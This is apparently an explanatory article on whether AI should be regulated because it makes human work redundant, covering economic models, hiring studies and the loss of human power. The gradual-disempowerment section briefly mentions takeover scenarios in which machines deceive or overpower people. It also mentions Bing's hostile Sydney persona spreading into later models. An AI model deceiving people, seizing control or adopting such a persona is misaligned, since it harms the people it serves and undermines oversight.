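# Human redundancy as a basis for regulating AI

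## What does it mean to regulate AI because it makes people redundant?

Human redundancy means that nobody needs human work or decisions any longer, because machines do the same things better or more cheaply. Some campaigners, writers and lawmakers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause this, and that governments should regulate AI for that reason. In its simplest form, the idea is that replacing people can itself be a reason to regulate AI, even when the AI works as its makers intended and many companies compete to sell it.

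Redundancy differs from the usual grounds for regulating AI, such as harm and competition. Suppose a small accountancy office buys software that prepares its clients' accounts. If the software makes mistakes and a client is fined, lawmakers can respond with harm-based regulation, which applies when someone suffers, or is at risk of, an injury or a violation of rights. The UK parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues for AI law of this kind. If one vendor buys up its rivals and doubles the price, the natural response is competition-based regulation, which applies when firms gain or abuse market power, or compete unfairly. Now suppose the software is accurate, secure and cheap, ten vendors offer it, and the office therefore dismisses its bookkeeper. Neither kind of regulation obviously applies here. Redundancy-based regulation would,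 because it applies when machines replace people, whether or not anyone can show another injury or a market abuse.

Losing a livelihood is a harm in the ordinary sense, but under a redundancy-based rule a regulator only has to prove that AI replaces people, without also proving harm.

### A family of arguments

The case for regulating AI because it makes people redundant is a set of related arguments scattered across essays, economic models, open letters, bills and a few legal texts. No single author, statute or school has set it out as a doctrine, and the people who make these arguments often disagree about what is wrong with replacing people. "Human redundancy" does not appear to be the stated basis of any law or official policy, although legal scholars may well have used the phrase.

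Brazil comes closest to having a legal basis for such regulation. Its 1988 Constitution lists "protection in the face of automation" among the rights of workers and leaves the details to a statute. Members of Congress introduced bills on the subject from 1988 onwards, but none passed. The Prosecutor-General eventually went to court, arguing that the clause obliged lawmakers to protect workers as automatic devices took over more human labour. In *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* (2025), the Supremo Tribunal Federal unanimously found Congress at fault and gave it 24 months to legislate, until about October 2027.

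Under the Brazilian right, replacement is itself a reason for the state to act, so a worker need not show that the machine is faulty or its maker dominant. Luís Roberto Barroso, the justice who wrote the leading opinion, accepted that new jobs would appear, but remarked that an Uber driver is not going to turn into a computer programmer. Brazil's highest court nonetheless ruled out limits on technological progress, the most direct way to prevent replacement, because the Constitution promotes free enterprise and technological development as well as human labour. The justices pointed instead to training and stronger safety nets against unemployment.

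Elsewhere the idea tends to be mixed with others. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), a proposed procedure for checking AI projects, would require developers to judge whether their system could expose people to "displacement, redundancy, or a sense of worthlessness" in work, creative life or the community, and then to grade the harm from minor to catastrophic. Redundancy is one entry in this harm assessment, which covers one system at a time. In the press, Dodwell's *AI’s looming impact on jobs warrants some brakes on development* (2026) compares AI with drugs, which cannot go on sale without thorough testing. This argument rests on uncertainty about AI's effects, and it would hold whether AI turned out to create jobs or destroy them. A call for regulation can therefore be about jobs without being based on redundancy.

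### Four meanings of redundancy

People discussing AI and work often conflate four different events: the automation of a task, the loss of a job, the loss of demand for labour in general, and the loss of any need for human decisions. The accountancy office can illustrate all four.

Automating a task means that a machine takes over one piece of somebody's work. For example, if software sorts the receipts, a bookkeeper has a free hour each day. What happens to her next depends on whether the software complements her or substitutes for her. A machine complements a worker when it makes her work more valuable, for instance because she now spends the hour advising clients who pay well for it. It substitutes for her when it does the work instead. The same program can complement the senior accountant who signs the accounts and substitute for the junior who used to draft them.

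In employment law, redundancy means losing a job. In Britain, broadly, an employee is redundant when the employer closes the workplace or needs fewer people to do work of a particular kind. The term describes the post and implies nothing about the abilities of the person who held it. The cause may be a machine, but it may also be a merger or the loss of a client, and a redundant bookkeeper may find the same work at another firm nearby.

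Labour redundancy is the loss of economic need for paid human work. In its full form, there are no job vacancies anywhere. Two centuries ago, the economist David Ricardo warned in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that machinery could "render the population redundant". In his example, a capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages, for a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half his workers to building a machine worth £7,500, while the other half go on producing £7,500 worth of food and necessaries. His total capital and profit are unchanged, but after he takes the £2,000 for his own expenses, only £5,500 remains to pay workers the following year, less than half of the original £13,000.

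Ricardo meant that there would be more people than the available money could employ. He expected that machines would allow larger savings, which would in time rebuild that fund, and he assumed that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". People who fear that AI will make labour redundant make a stronger claim, because they drop that assumption. If machines can run, repair and design other machines, new investment need not create new demand for workers.

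Economists often track such changes using the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work rather than for owning capital. Suppose the accountancy office has £500,000 a year left after its outside bills and pays £350,000 of it to staff and the rest to its owners. Its labour share is 70 per cent. If AI doubled the office's income to £1 million and staff pay rose to £400,000, the share would drop to 40 per cent even though staff earned more in total. A falling labour share is therefore a sign that workers' position is weakening relative to owners, and it can fall a long way before anyone is redundant.

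People's decisions can become redundant even while they keep their jobs and pay. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* describes a friend of the reviewer, a software engineer, whose colleagues now respond to every hard problem by asking why he does not just give it to Claude, an AI model. When he does, he has an impressive solution within minutes. He has kept his job, but he minds that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority. One anecdote proves little about workplaces in general, but this one shows a loss of agency without a loss of employment. Agency is the ability of people, individually or together, to make decisions that affect what happens. When people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture in this way, it is usually called disempowerment.

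The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "deep redundancy" to mean a state in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, at work or outside it. In his book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) also calls this condition "post-instrumental". A review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024), gives two of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots that keep a body fit while its owner sleeps, and brain editing that makes study pointless. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work alone "shallow redundancy" and regards it as the easier problem.

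How far this could go depends on the kind of AI. The bookkeeper can do other work if accounting software replaces her, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) would weaken that protection. Definitions of AGI differ, but the most relevant to redundancy is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Such a system could also take the payroll, insurance or teaching job for which she might retrain, though it would not by itself do physical work such as fixing a boiler. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would find lawful savings that no accountant had thought of, but the senior partner could not check its reasoning, so her signature on the accounts would add very little.

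### From Wiener to the present campaigns

The modern worry about thinking machines goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a passage reproduced in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he observed that no labourer can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and he expected machines to devalue the brain's routine decisions in the same way. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Wiener's answer was a society with values other than buying and selling. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) wrote to the head of the American car workers' union about the social consequences of automatic machinery.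 Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*, quotes the letter's forecast of a "factory without employees" and points out that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not occur. According to Time magazine, however, Wiener thought the crisis very likely if a third world war came, since machines would fill the places of conscripted workers and keep them afterwards. That war never came, but seven decades of employment since then are still a reason to doubt anyone who repeats the forecast without explaining what has changed.

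The German philosopher Günther Anders shifted the focus from wages to self-respect. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human Being", 1956) he described a "Promethean shame" that people feel before the machines they have made, which Jacobin's engineer might recognise. Campaigners now use obsolescence as a charge against particular companies. According to Jacobin, Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete* treats it as a problem of political economy and accuses a tiny group of people of trying to make everyone else obsolete. The book's publisher, OR Books, says the richest companies in history are racing to replace human labour, "all of it". The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter against a rush to build such systems, lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" first among its concerns.

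### The argument in four premises

Put together from these scattered sources, the case for redundancy-based regulation runs as follows.

1. AI can replace people in much or all of the work and decision-making for which others now depend on them.
2. Replacement costs people something important: their income, their power or their purpose.
3. Other rules and policies do not prevent that loss.
4. Regulation can prevent it at an acceptable cost.

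If all four hold, governments have a reason to regulate AI because it makes people redundant.

Premise 1 is both a factual claim and a forecast. Even if a machine can do a job, employers may keep paying people to do it because people may be cheaper or customers may prefer them, and new work may also appear. Supporting the premise therefore requires economics as well as a view of what AI will be able to do, and an explanation of why AI would make people redundant when the steam shovel and the automatic factory did not.

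Premise 2 contains three separate complaints, about income, power and purpose. If people lose only their income when they are replaced, a government can in principle compensate them with money. Lost power is harder to compensate for. People have bargaining power because workers can strike and governments need people to pay taxes and staff armies and offices. Someone who lives on state payments and isn't needed for any of these things may have little. People could lose their purpose even in a world where everyone was rich and every vote counted, which is the world Bostrom asks about. Those who fear for incomes and those who fear for purpose can therefore both support regulating AI but want different laws.

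*The Human Utility Factor* (2026) directly supports premise 3. It surveys thirty-two governance frameworks and argues that none of them can detect displacement across a whole economy, because they were designed to govern individual AI systems. This is a real gap in AI governance, but the premise concerns law and policy as a whole. Unemployment insurance, pensions, employment law and income tax all affect displaced workers without mentioning AI. Rules on harm and competition may also apply to displacement more than the example of the bookkeeper suggests.

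Premise 4 depends on the kind of regulation. A government could ban or cap the AI systems most able to replace people, or it could tax automation. It could also impose a human requirement, a law under which a person must do a task, be present, make a decision or answer for it. Ricardo's objection applies to all of these measures. He had shown that machinery could injure labourers, but he held that no state could safely discourage it, because capital would move abroad and take all of its demand for labour with it. Lobel (2024) argues in *The Case for Automation Rights* that the law may need to require the machine where AI demonstrably outperforms human decision-makers. If a program diagnoses a disease more reliably than doctors do, a rule that leaves the diagnosis to doctors harms patients. A limit also needs enough political support to pass, and must survive competition from countries without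 one.

The argument works only if all its premises concern the same kind of redundancy. Evidence that software can sort receipts supports premise 1 for tasks, but the most serious versions of premise 2, in which people lose their influence over the state, concern the redundancy of labour or of human decisions. An advocate who uses both still has to show that redundant tasks lead to redundant labour or decisions. The same point can support narrower regulation. All four premises might hold for judges' decisions but not for bookkeeping, in which case a government could require human judges and still let software keep the accounts.

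## Could AI make human labour redundant, and has it begun to?

AI could in theory end the economy's need for human work while most people still had jobs. Nothing close to that has happened yet. In the United States and France, employers are hiring fewer young people in the occupations whose tasks AI does best, but neither country shows a general loss of jobs to AI. Economists disagree about how much of the decline in hiring young people AI has caused.

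### From tasks to jobs

Economists usually analyse automation with a task model. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks and compare whether a person or a machine does each task more cheaply.

Suppose an accountancy firm employs ten bookkeepers, who spend half their time entering data and half talking to clients. Software takes over the data entry, so each set of accounts needs half as much human time. With the same clients, the firm needs only five bookkeepers. If lower fees bring in twice as many clients, it needs all ten. If it also starts selling a new service, such as monthly advice on cash flow, it may need twelve.

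Growing demand and new kinds of work have kept most people employed since Ricardo's time, even as machines took over old tasks. But they create jobs only if there is still work that machines cannot do cheaply. As long as a client call requires a bookkeeper, every new client creates work for bookkeepers. If the software handles the calls as well, the firm can take on a thousand more clients without hiring anyone. A new service also creates no jobs if the same software can provide it from the first day. AGI could take over new tasks as well as old ones, unlike the steam shovel, which left people plenty of other work.

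### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Employers might still hire people even if AI did every task better, because of comparative advantage, a principle Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. It can be worth leaving some work to a less productive partner if that frees the more productive one for something else.

Suppose AI can write 10 memos or cook 4 meals with one compute-hour, an hour's use of a given set of computer chips and the machines they control. A person can write 1 memo or cook 2 meals in an hour. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2.5 memos for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a memo. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking. If she cooks for an hour, she frees half a compute-hour, in which the AI can write 5 memos, compared with the 1 she could have written herself.

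The AI also limits her wage. Nobody will pay her more for two meals than the price of the half compute-hour the AI needs to make them. If a compute-hour costs $10, she can earn at most $5 an hour. If the price drops to 50 cents, she can earn at most 25 cents an hour.

| | Compute-hour at $10 | Compute-hour at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a meal cooked by AI | $2.50 | 12.5 cents |
| Most a cook can earn in an hour | $5 | 25 cents |
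| Meals that an hour's wage buys | 2 | 2 |
| Hours of work to pay $1,000 in rent | 200 | 4,000 |

Cheap compute also makes meals cheap, so an hour's wage buys two meals at either price. But the cook's wage buys less of whatever AI does not make cheaper. If her rent stays at $1,000 a month, she would have to work 4,000 hours a month to pay it, and a month has only about 730 hours.

Comparative advantage therefore gives people something worth selling, but the price may be too low to live on, as Wiener said of the labourer competing with a steam shovel. Their work may also be worth too little for anyone to bother hiring them. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the common comparison of AGI's relationship with people to people's relationship with ants. Instructing and supervising ants would cost more than their work is worth, so people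 do not hire them, although some argue that trade with ants could be useful because human time is valuable. Similarly, an employer who has to spend 30 cents an hour supervising a cook whose meals are worth 25 cents would not hire her at any wage. A legal minimum wage could end the job much sooner. The US federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, so an employer who had to pay it would already choose the AI when compute cost $10.

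### An economy that would not miss its workers

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In his model, people and computers can both contribute to any kind of work, and the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is compute, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of a person's labour. For an hour of the cook's work, α is half a compute-hour. If no amount of compute could match her, α would be infinite.

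Restrepo's two main assumptions are that the economy develops AGI and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. This is broader than the usual definitions because it includes physical work.

He then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges. In the long run, computers take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose, for example, that only people grew food and computers did everything else. As compute multiplied, other goods would become plentiful, and food would become so expensive by comparison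 that moving compute into farming would be profitable. People might keep farming too, but growth would no longer depend on them.

From then on, labour and compute simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replicate everybody's work, and A is what one unit of compute can produce. Each worker earns the value of the compute that would replace her, and labour's share of national income is H/(Q + H). People who do supplementary work that computers leave alone earn less than this ceiling, because otherwise it would pay to automate their work too.

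Labour's share of income can shrink even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. Suppose 100 people each do work worth half a compute-hour every hour, or 50 compute-hours altogether. If machines supply another 50 compute-hours, labour receives half of all income. If they supply 950, it receives 5 per cent, and if they supply 49,950, it receives 0.1 per cent. Between the first case and the last, the economy grows to 500 times its original size and all the growth goes to the owners of the computers, which may also give them political power over everyone else.

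Restrepo even concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. Any group of them could in principle move to a zone without AGI and produce what they produce now, so a competitive economy must pay them at least what they could make there. But this applies to total wages, and particular workers could lose a great deal. A programmer with a rare skill, for example, loses the premium she earns for it once AI can do the last task that only people with that skill could do. Wages adjust gradually if scarce compute slows automation, but hers could drop suddenly if compute is plentiful and firms are only waiting for a better AI method.

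He writes that "AGI does not render labor redundant; it makes it replicable through costly computation", meaning that labour would still have a price. But he also writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI they would not be missed. In his model, anyone who wants a job can find one, but people can still be redundant in the sense that the economy does not need them.

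### What the model depends on

Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines physical work requires. If robots lagged far behind AI software, building, nursing and repairs would be bottlenecks because only people could do them. Pay in those jobs would eventually rise as cheap AI made the rest of the economy richer, although displaced office workers competing for them might hold it down at first. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted in February that leading AI systems still struggled to count objects in an image and to reason about physical space. Such software weaknesses have tended not to last, but the need to build and power many millions of robots could delay the automation of physical work for longer.

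Some customers also want a human to do the work. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to the model, gives the example of sport, where people pay to watch human struggle and achievement. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Both are probably right, because a spectator wants to see a person compete and a patient mainly wants to get well.

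How far this preference protects labour depends on what people buy as they become richer. If they always spent a tenth of their income on human performers, carers and craftspeople, the labour share could not fall much below a tenth. But it would still shrink towards zero if each person bought only a fixed amount, such as ten concert tickets a year. Thompson and colleagues point out that rising incomes have shifted spending towards health care, entertainment and education. This could keep the labour share higher than in the model, but only if people keep wanting human doctors, entertainers and teachers.

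Compute may stay scarce for a long time, which would also protect workers. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform at most 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. The comparison is rough, since replacing a worker might take far more or far less computing than her brain does. Thompson and colleagues add that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around the turn of the century to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. But Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that employing people for computer vision tasks would remain worthwhile for decades,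 even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Wages are most at risk if production needs something besides labour and computing power that stays scarce, such as land, energy or minerals. Suppose a kitchen costs $20 an hour to rent. Robots can cook 40 meals there in an hour, using 10 compute-hours at 50 cents each, so each meal costs 62.5 cents, including rent. A human cook makes 2 meals in that hour, which sell for $1.25 in total at the robots' price. Her employer would lose $18.75 even if she worked for nothing. Full labour redundancy, with no vacancies at any wage, is therefore possible if AI uses scarce resources so much better than people do that no employer can afford to let people use them.

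Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages breaks down in this case. He replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that people would in any case gain as owners of these resources. Wages and rents combined would rise in his model, but someone with only her labour to sell would not share in the rents. Thompson and colleagues also question the gains to workers, because the model compares full automation with none. Today's workers start from an economy that is already partly automated, and it is unclear whether they would gain from automating the rest.

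### Checking the machines' work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human work to remain scarce for another reason: somebody has to check what AI produces. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as compute grows, but verification still takes an experienced person's time. AI first spread where people can check the results in seconds, such as in images and short pieces of code. As it takes on longer tasks, it can produce far more than anyone can check. The most valuable human work is then deciding what the machines should do, verifying that they have done it, and taking responsibility if they have not.

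This need for verification will create jobs only if somebody pays for the work. Suppose a firm uses AI to prepare tax returns, and an accountant charges $60 to check each one. If 3 returns in 100 contain an error that costs $3,000, the expected loss on each unchecked return is $90, so the check is worth paying for. But if clients bear two-thirds of the loss, the firm's expected loss is only $30, and it saves money by sending the returns out unchecked. Catalini and colleagues warn that firms will often have an incentive to skip verification, and that measured output will grow while hidden errors accumulate.

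Even firms that pay for verification may need few people to do it, and they may run out of people who can. Accountants learn to spot errors partly by preparing accounts as juniors, so a firm that automates junior work also stops training its future checkers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Senior staff also help to train their own replacements whenever they write down what they know in a form an AI system can learn from.

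The theory depends mainly on AI being unable to check AI. Catalini and colleagues argue that automated checks create false confidence because the checking system may have the same blind spots as the system that did the work. But in some fields, machines can already verify results reliably. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a mathematical proof written by AI, so a person only has to check that the theorem is the one she wanted. If engineers find similar tests for accounts, contracts or medical diagnoses, the need for human verification will protect far fewer jobs.

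### What AI can finish unaided

AI has quickly become able to finish longer and harder tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, note that AI's score on software engineering tests rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. They also cite a 2025 comparison in which AI did at least as well as professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks.

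When people have to check an AI's work, doubling its success rate can much more than double the labour it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the AI's attempt takes her half an hour, and she does the whole task herself if the attempt has failed. At a success rate of 25 per cent, she saves an average of 15 minutes per task. At 50 per cent, she saves an hour. An employer might therefore see little benefit from AI for years and then a large one within months.

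Such tests cover individual tasks, so matching professionals nearly half the time does not mean AI can do half of a professional's job. Using AI can also cost more than paying a person. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues wrote that many tasks would still cost far more to do with AI than with people.

### The estimate of nearly 100 million jobs

Some forecasts turn judgements about tasks directly into numbers of lost jobs. In a prominent example, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs, well over half the total, within ten years. The minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee prepared the report for Senator Bernie Sanders.

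The staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a federal database. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model whether AI or other machines could do each task within ten years, with four possible answers: fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They then multiplied each percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results, which gave an estimated total of 97 million displaced workers.

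For bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, the method gives a loss of 76 per cent, or about 1.26 million jobs. But a firm whose machines do 76 per cent of the work will shed 76 of every 100 clerks if clients want the same amount of bookkeeping as before, and keep all 100 if the lower price leads clients to want about four times as much. The method does not account for growing demand, new tasks or the cost of the machines. That cost matters especially for fast food and counter workers, because restaurants would have to buy and maintain machines for the physical work. These workers account for the largest loss in the report, at 3.3 million jobs or 89 per cent of the occupation. GPT-4.1 also had no special information about what machines would be able to do in 2035.

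The Senate HELP Committee minority staff acknowledge that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and call their result one potential future. Their method can help identify which occupations to watch but cannot support an estimate of how many jobs will disappear.

Their report has better evidence of displacement elsewhere. The bank JPMorgan Chase told investors that it expected the number of operations staff to fall by about 10 per cent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 per cent. It expects AI and other tools to raise productivity faster than demand grows. The staff also cite research by economists at MIT and Boston University, who found that between 1987 and 2016 automation displaced more US labour than new kinds of work absorbed. The layoffs the report lists are less convincing as evidence about AI, because its totals for Amazon and Meta go back to 2022 and ChatGPT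 only appeared in November of that year.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use an AI model's ratings of tasks, but only to sort occupations by their exposure to AI. They then count jobs using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that stayed in the data throughout.

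Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most AI-exposed of five groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

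Some details point to AI as a cause. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work. The gap also widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, rather than dismissing more of them.

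Other details make AI's role less certain. Before any adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for differences in education, the gap shrank to about 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it shrank to 8 points, which they could not statistically distinguish from zero. The education adjustment may hide part of AI's effect, because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. But exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The three economists therefore describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. Iscenko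 and Millet (2026) go further and call the AI explanation of an earlier version of the figures flawed.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, compares combinations of industry and state. In the fifth of these combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But hiring dropped immediately, before many firms could have reorganised their work around AI, so something else probably contributed.

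In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) also found that hiring of young people had fallen most in exposed occupations. The study used administrative records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 and a survey of firms' use of AI. It covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). After November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline in the most exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires a year. These occupations include translators, interpreters and journalists.

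But young people were also leaving their jobs less often. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 6 per cent in the least exposed, Le Monde Informatique reports. Suppose a company has 100 young employees and used to hire 40 and lose 40 every year. If hires fall by 28.3 per cent and departures by 23 per cent, it now hires about 29 and loses about 31, so the number of young employees falls by only two in a year. This helps to explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found a large change in hiring but no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The fall in departures also leaves the direction of cause unclear, since a company may be hiring fewer people simply because fewer are leaving.

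### Why the studies differ, and what they leave open

These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. In France, hiring of young people also fell in the least exposed occupations, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The American and French economists both focus on the additional decline in exposed occupations, but they measure it differently. The 19 per cent figure refers to the number of people in work, while the 28.3 per cent figure refers to new permanent contracts, so the French figure does not show a larger loss of jobs than the American one.

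A gap between occupations can also overstate how many people end up without work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten newcomers who would once have entered exposed occupations take other jobs instead, the numbers become 90 and 110. Exposed occupations then employ 18 per cent fewer young people than the others, although everyone has a job. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 per cent, while it grew in every older age group. Other jobs therefore made up for most of the decline in exposed occupations, but young people did not see the employment growth that older workers did.

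All of this evidence comes from an early stage of AI's adoption. Genre and Parpais report, from a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. Firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the following three years. Economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor) conclude that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

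More hiring data will not settle whether AI can make labour redundant altogether. If entry-level hiring collapsed, the young people affected might still find other work, as workers have after earlier waves of automation. Strong employment would not rule out redundancy either. In Restrepo's model, everyone can have a job while labour's share of income falls almost to zero. A government would therefore need to track that share as well as employment, and check whether pay in automated occupations had begun to follow the price of compute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found effects of AI on the number of young people employed but not on their base pay.

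## Would people who are no longer needed lose power?

People who were no longer needed would probably lose some power, because governments and companies would risk less by ignoring them. How much they lost would depend on how well votes, courts and property rights held up once nobody relied on their work. Norway is an encouraging example, because it has lived on oil money for decades without becoming less democratic. But it still needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and no country has yet stopped needing its people in these roles.

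### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow process in which people lose influence because one organisation after another finds that machines do its work better. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and each one may do what its users ask. Many other accounts of dangerous AI describe a sudden takeover by machines that deceive or overpower people.

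Today, the economy, the state and culture mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also have influence simply because they are needed. A government that needs healthy soldiers and skilled taxpayers has a reason to build hospitals and schools even if nobody can vote it out. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

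Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national output has gone to workers for more than a century. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of the results. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a coffee because they earn a living from it, and the customer can pay for it because she earns a living too. If AI did the work, the money would go to its owners, and companies would produce what those owners wanted. Workers would also lose the power that comes from being able to refuse work. A company that makes something harmful may struggle to hire good chemists today, but it could run as many copies of an AI chemist as it could afford.

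Firms would have strong reasons to hand work and decisions to AI. If one firm has a manager approve every purchase and its rival lets AI decide in seconds, the rival will probably win customers. Employers also have to pay social security contributions and follow minimum wage and safety rules for people, but they have few such duties when they use software. And if students expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

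States depend on people for staff as well as taxes. Soldiers, police officers and clerks come from the public and can refuse orders. A ruler who tells troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that some may refuse because they have relatives in it. A ruler with automated weapons would not have this concern, and automated surveillance could identify the organisers before a crowd formed. Laws might stay the same, but if AI systems drafted and interpreted them, citizens might need another AI system to find out what their rights were.

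Culture, including beliefs, customs, art and media, has so far needed people to pass it on. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what circulated, such a belief could keep spreading however much it hurt people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and fairly harmless example of Sydney, a moody, hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. This is weaker evidence than the examples from the economy and the state, because Sydney spread largely through people who enjoyed the story.

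Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. Many Indigenous artists in North America, for example, have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, but their cultures have little influence on the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, housing or basic freedom, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

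### How one loss could lead to another

If companies stopped needing workers, voters could still tax the companies to make up for what people lose in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this might fail because companies can use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades, and replacing workers would give AI companies more profit to spend this way.

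A remedy can also give the government new power over citizens. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This would keep people from going hungry, but citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it. Officials could threaten to stop a critic's payments, and the critic would have no taxes to withhold in return. A government might also protect the public from manipulative AI by deciding what AI systems may publish, but it would then control what those systems told citizens about the government.

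These examples show that losses of power can reinforce each other, but they don't have to. Voters who still control the state can limit corporate lobbying, add a right to an income to the constitution and protect independent courts. They would have to do this while companies and governments still needed them, because they would have less to bargain with afterward.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases a similar argument on countries that depend on oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a government with oil revenue gains little by educating its people or helping them find work. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces labour to put governments and companies everywhere in a similar position, which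 they call the intelligence curse.

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 70 from taxes on wages and 30 from taxes on companies. It can spend 5 units on schools, which will raise wages by 10 per cent, or on power lines for data centres, which will raise company profits by 10 per cent. The schools bring in 7 units of extra tax and the power lines bring in 3. AI then replaces most workers, so wages supply only 10 units of revenue and companies supply 90. Now the schools bring in 1 unit and the power lines bring in 9.

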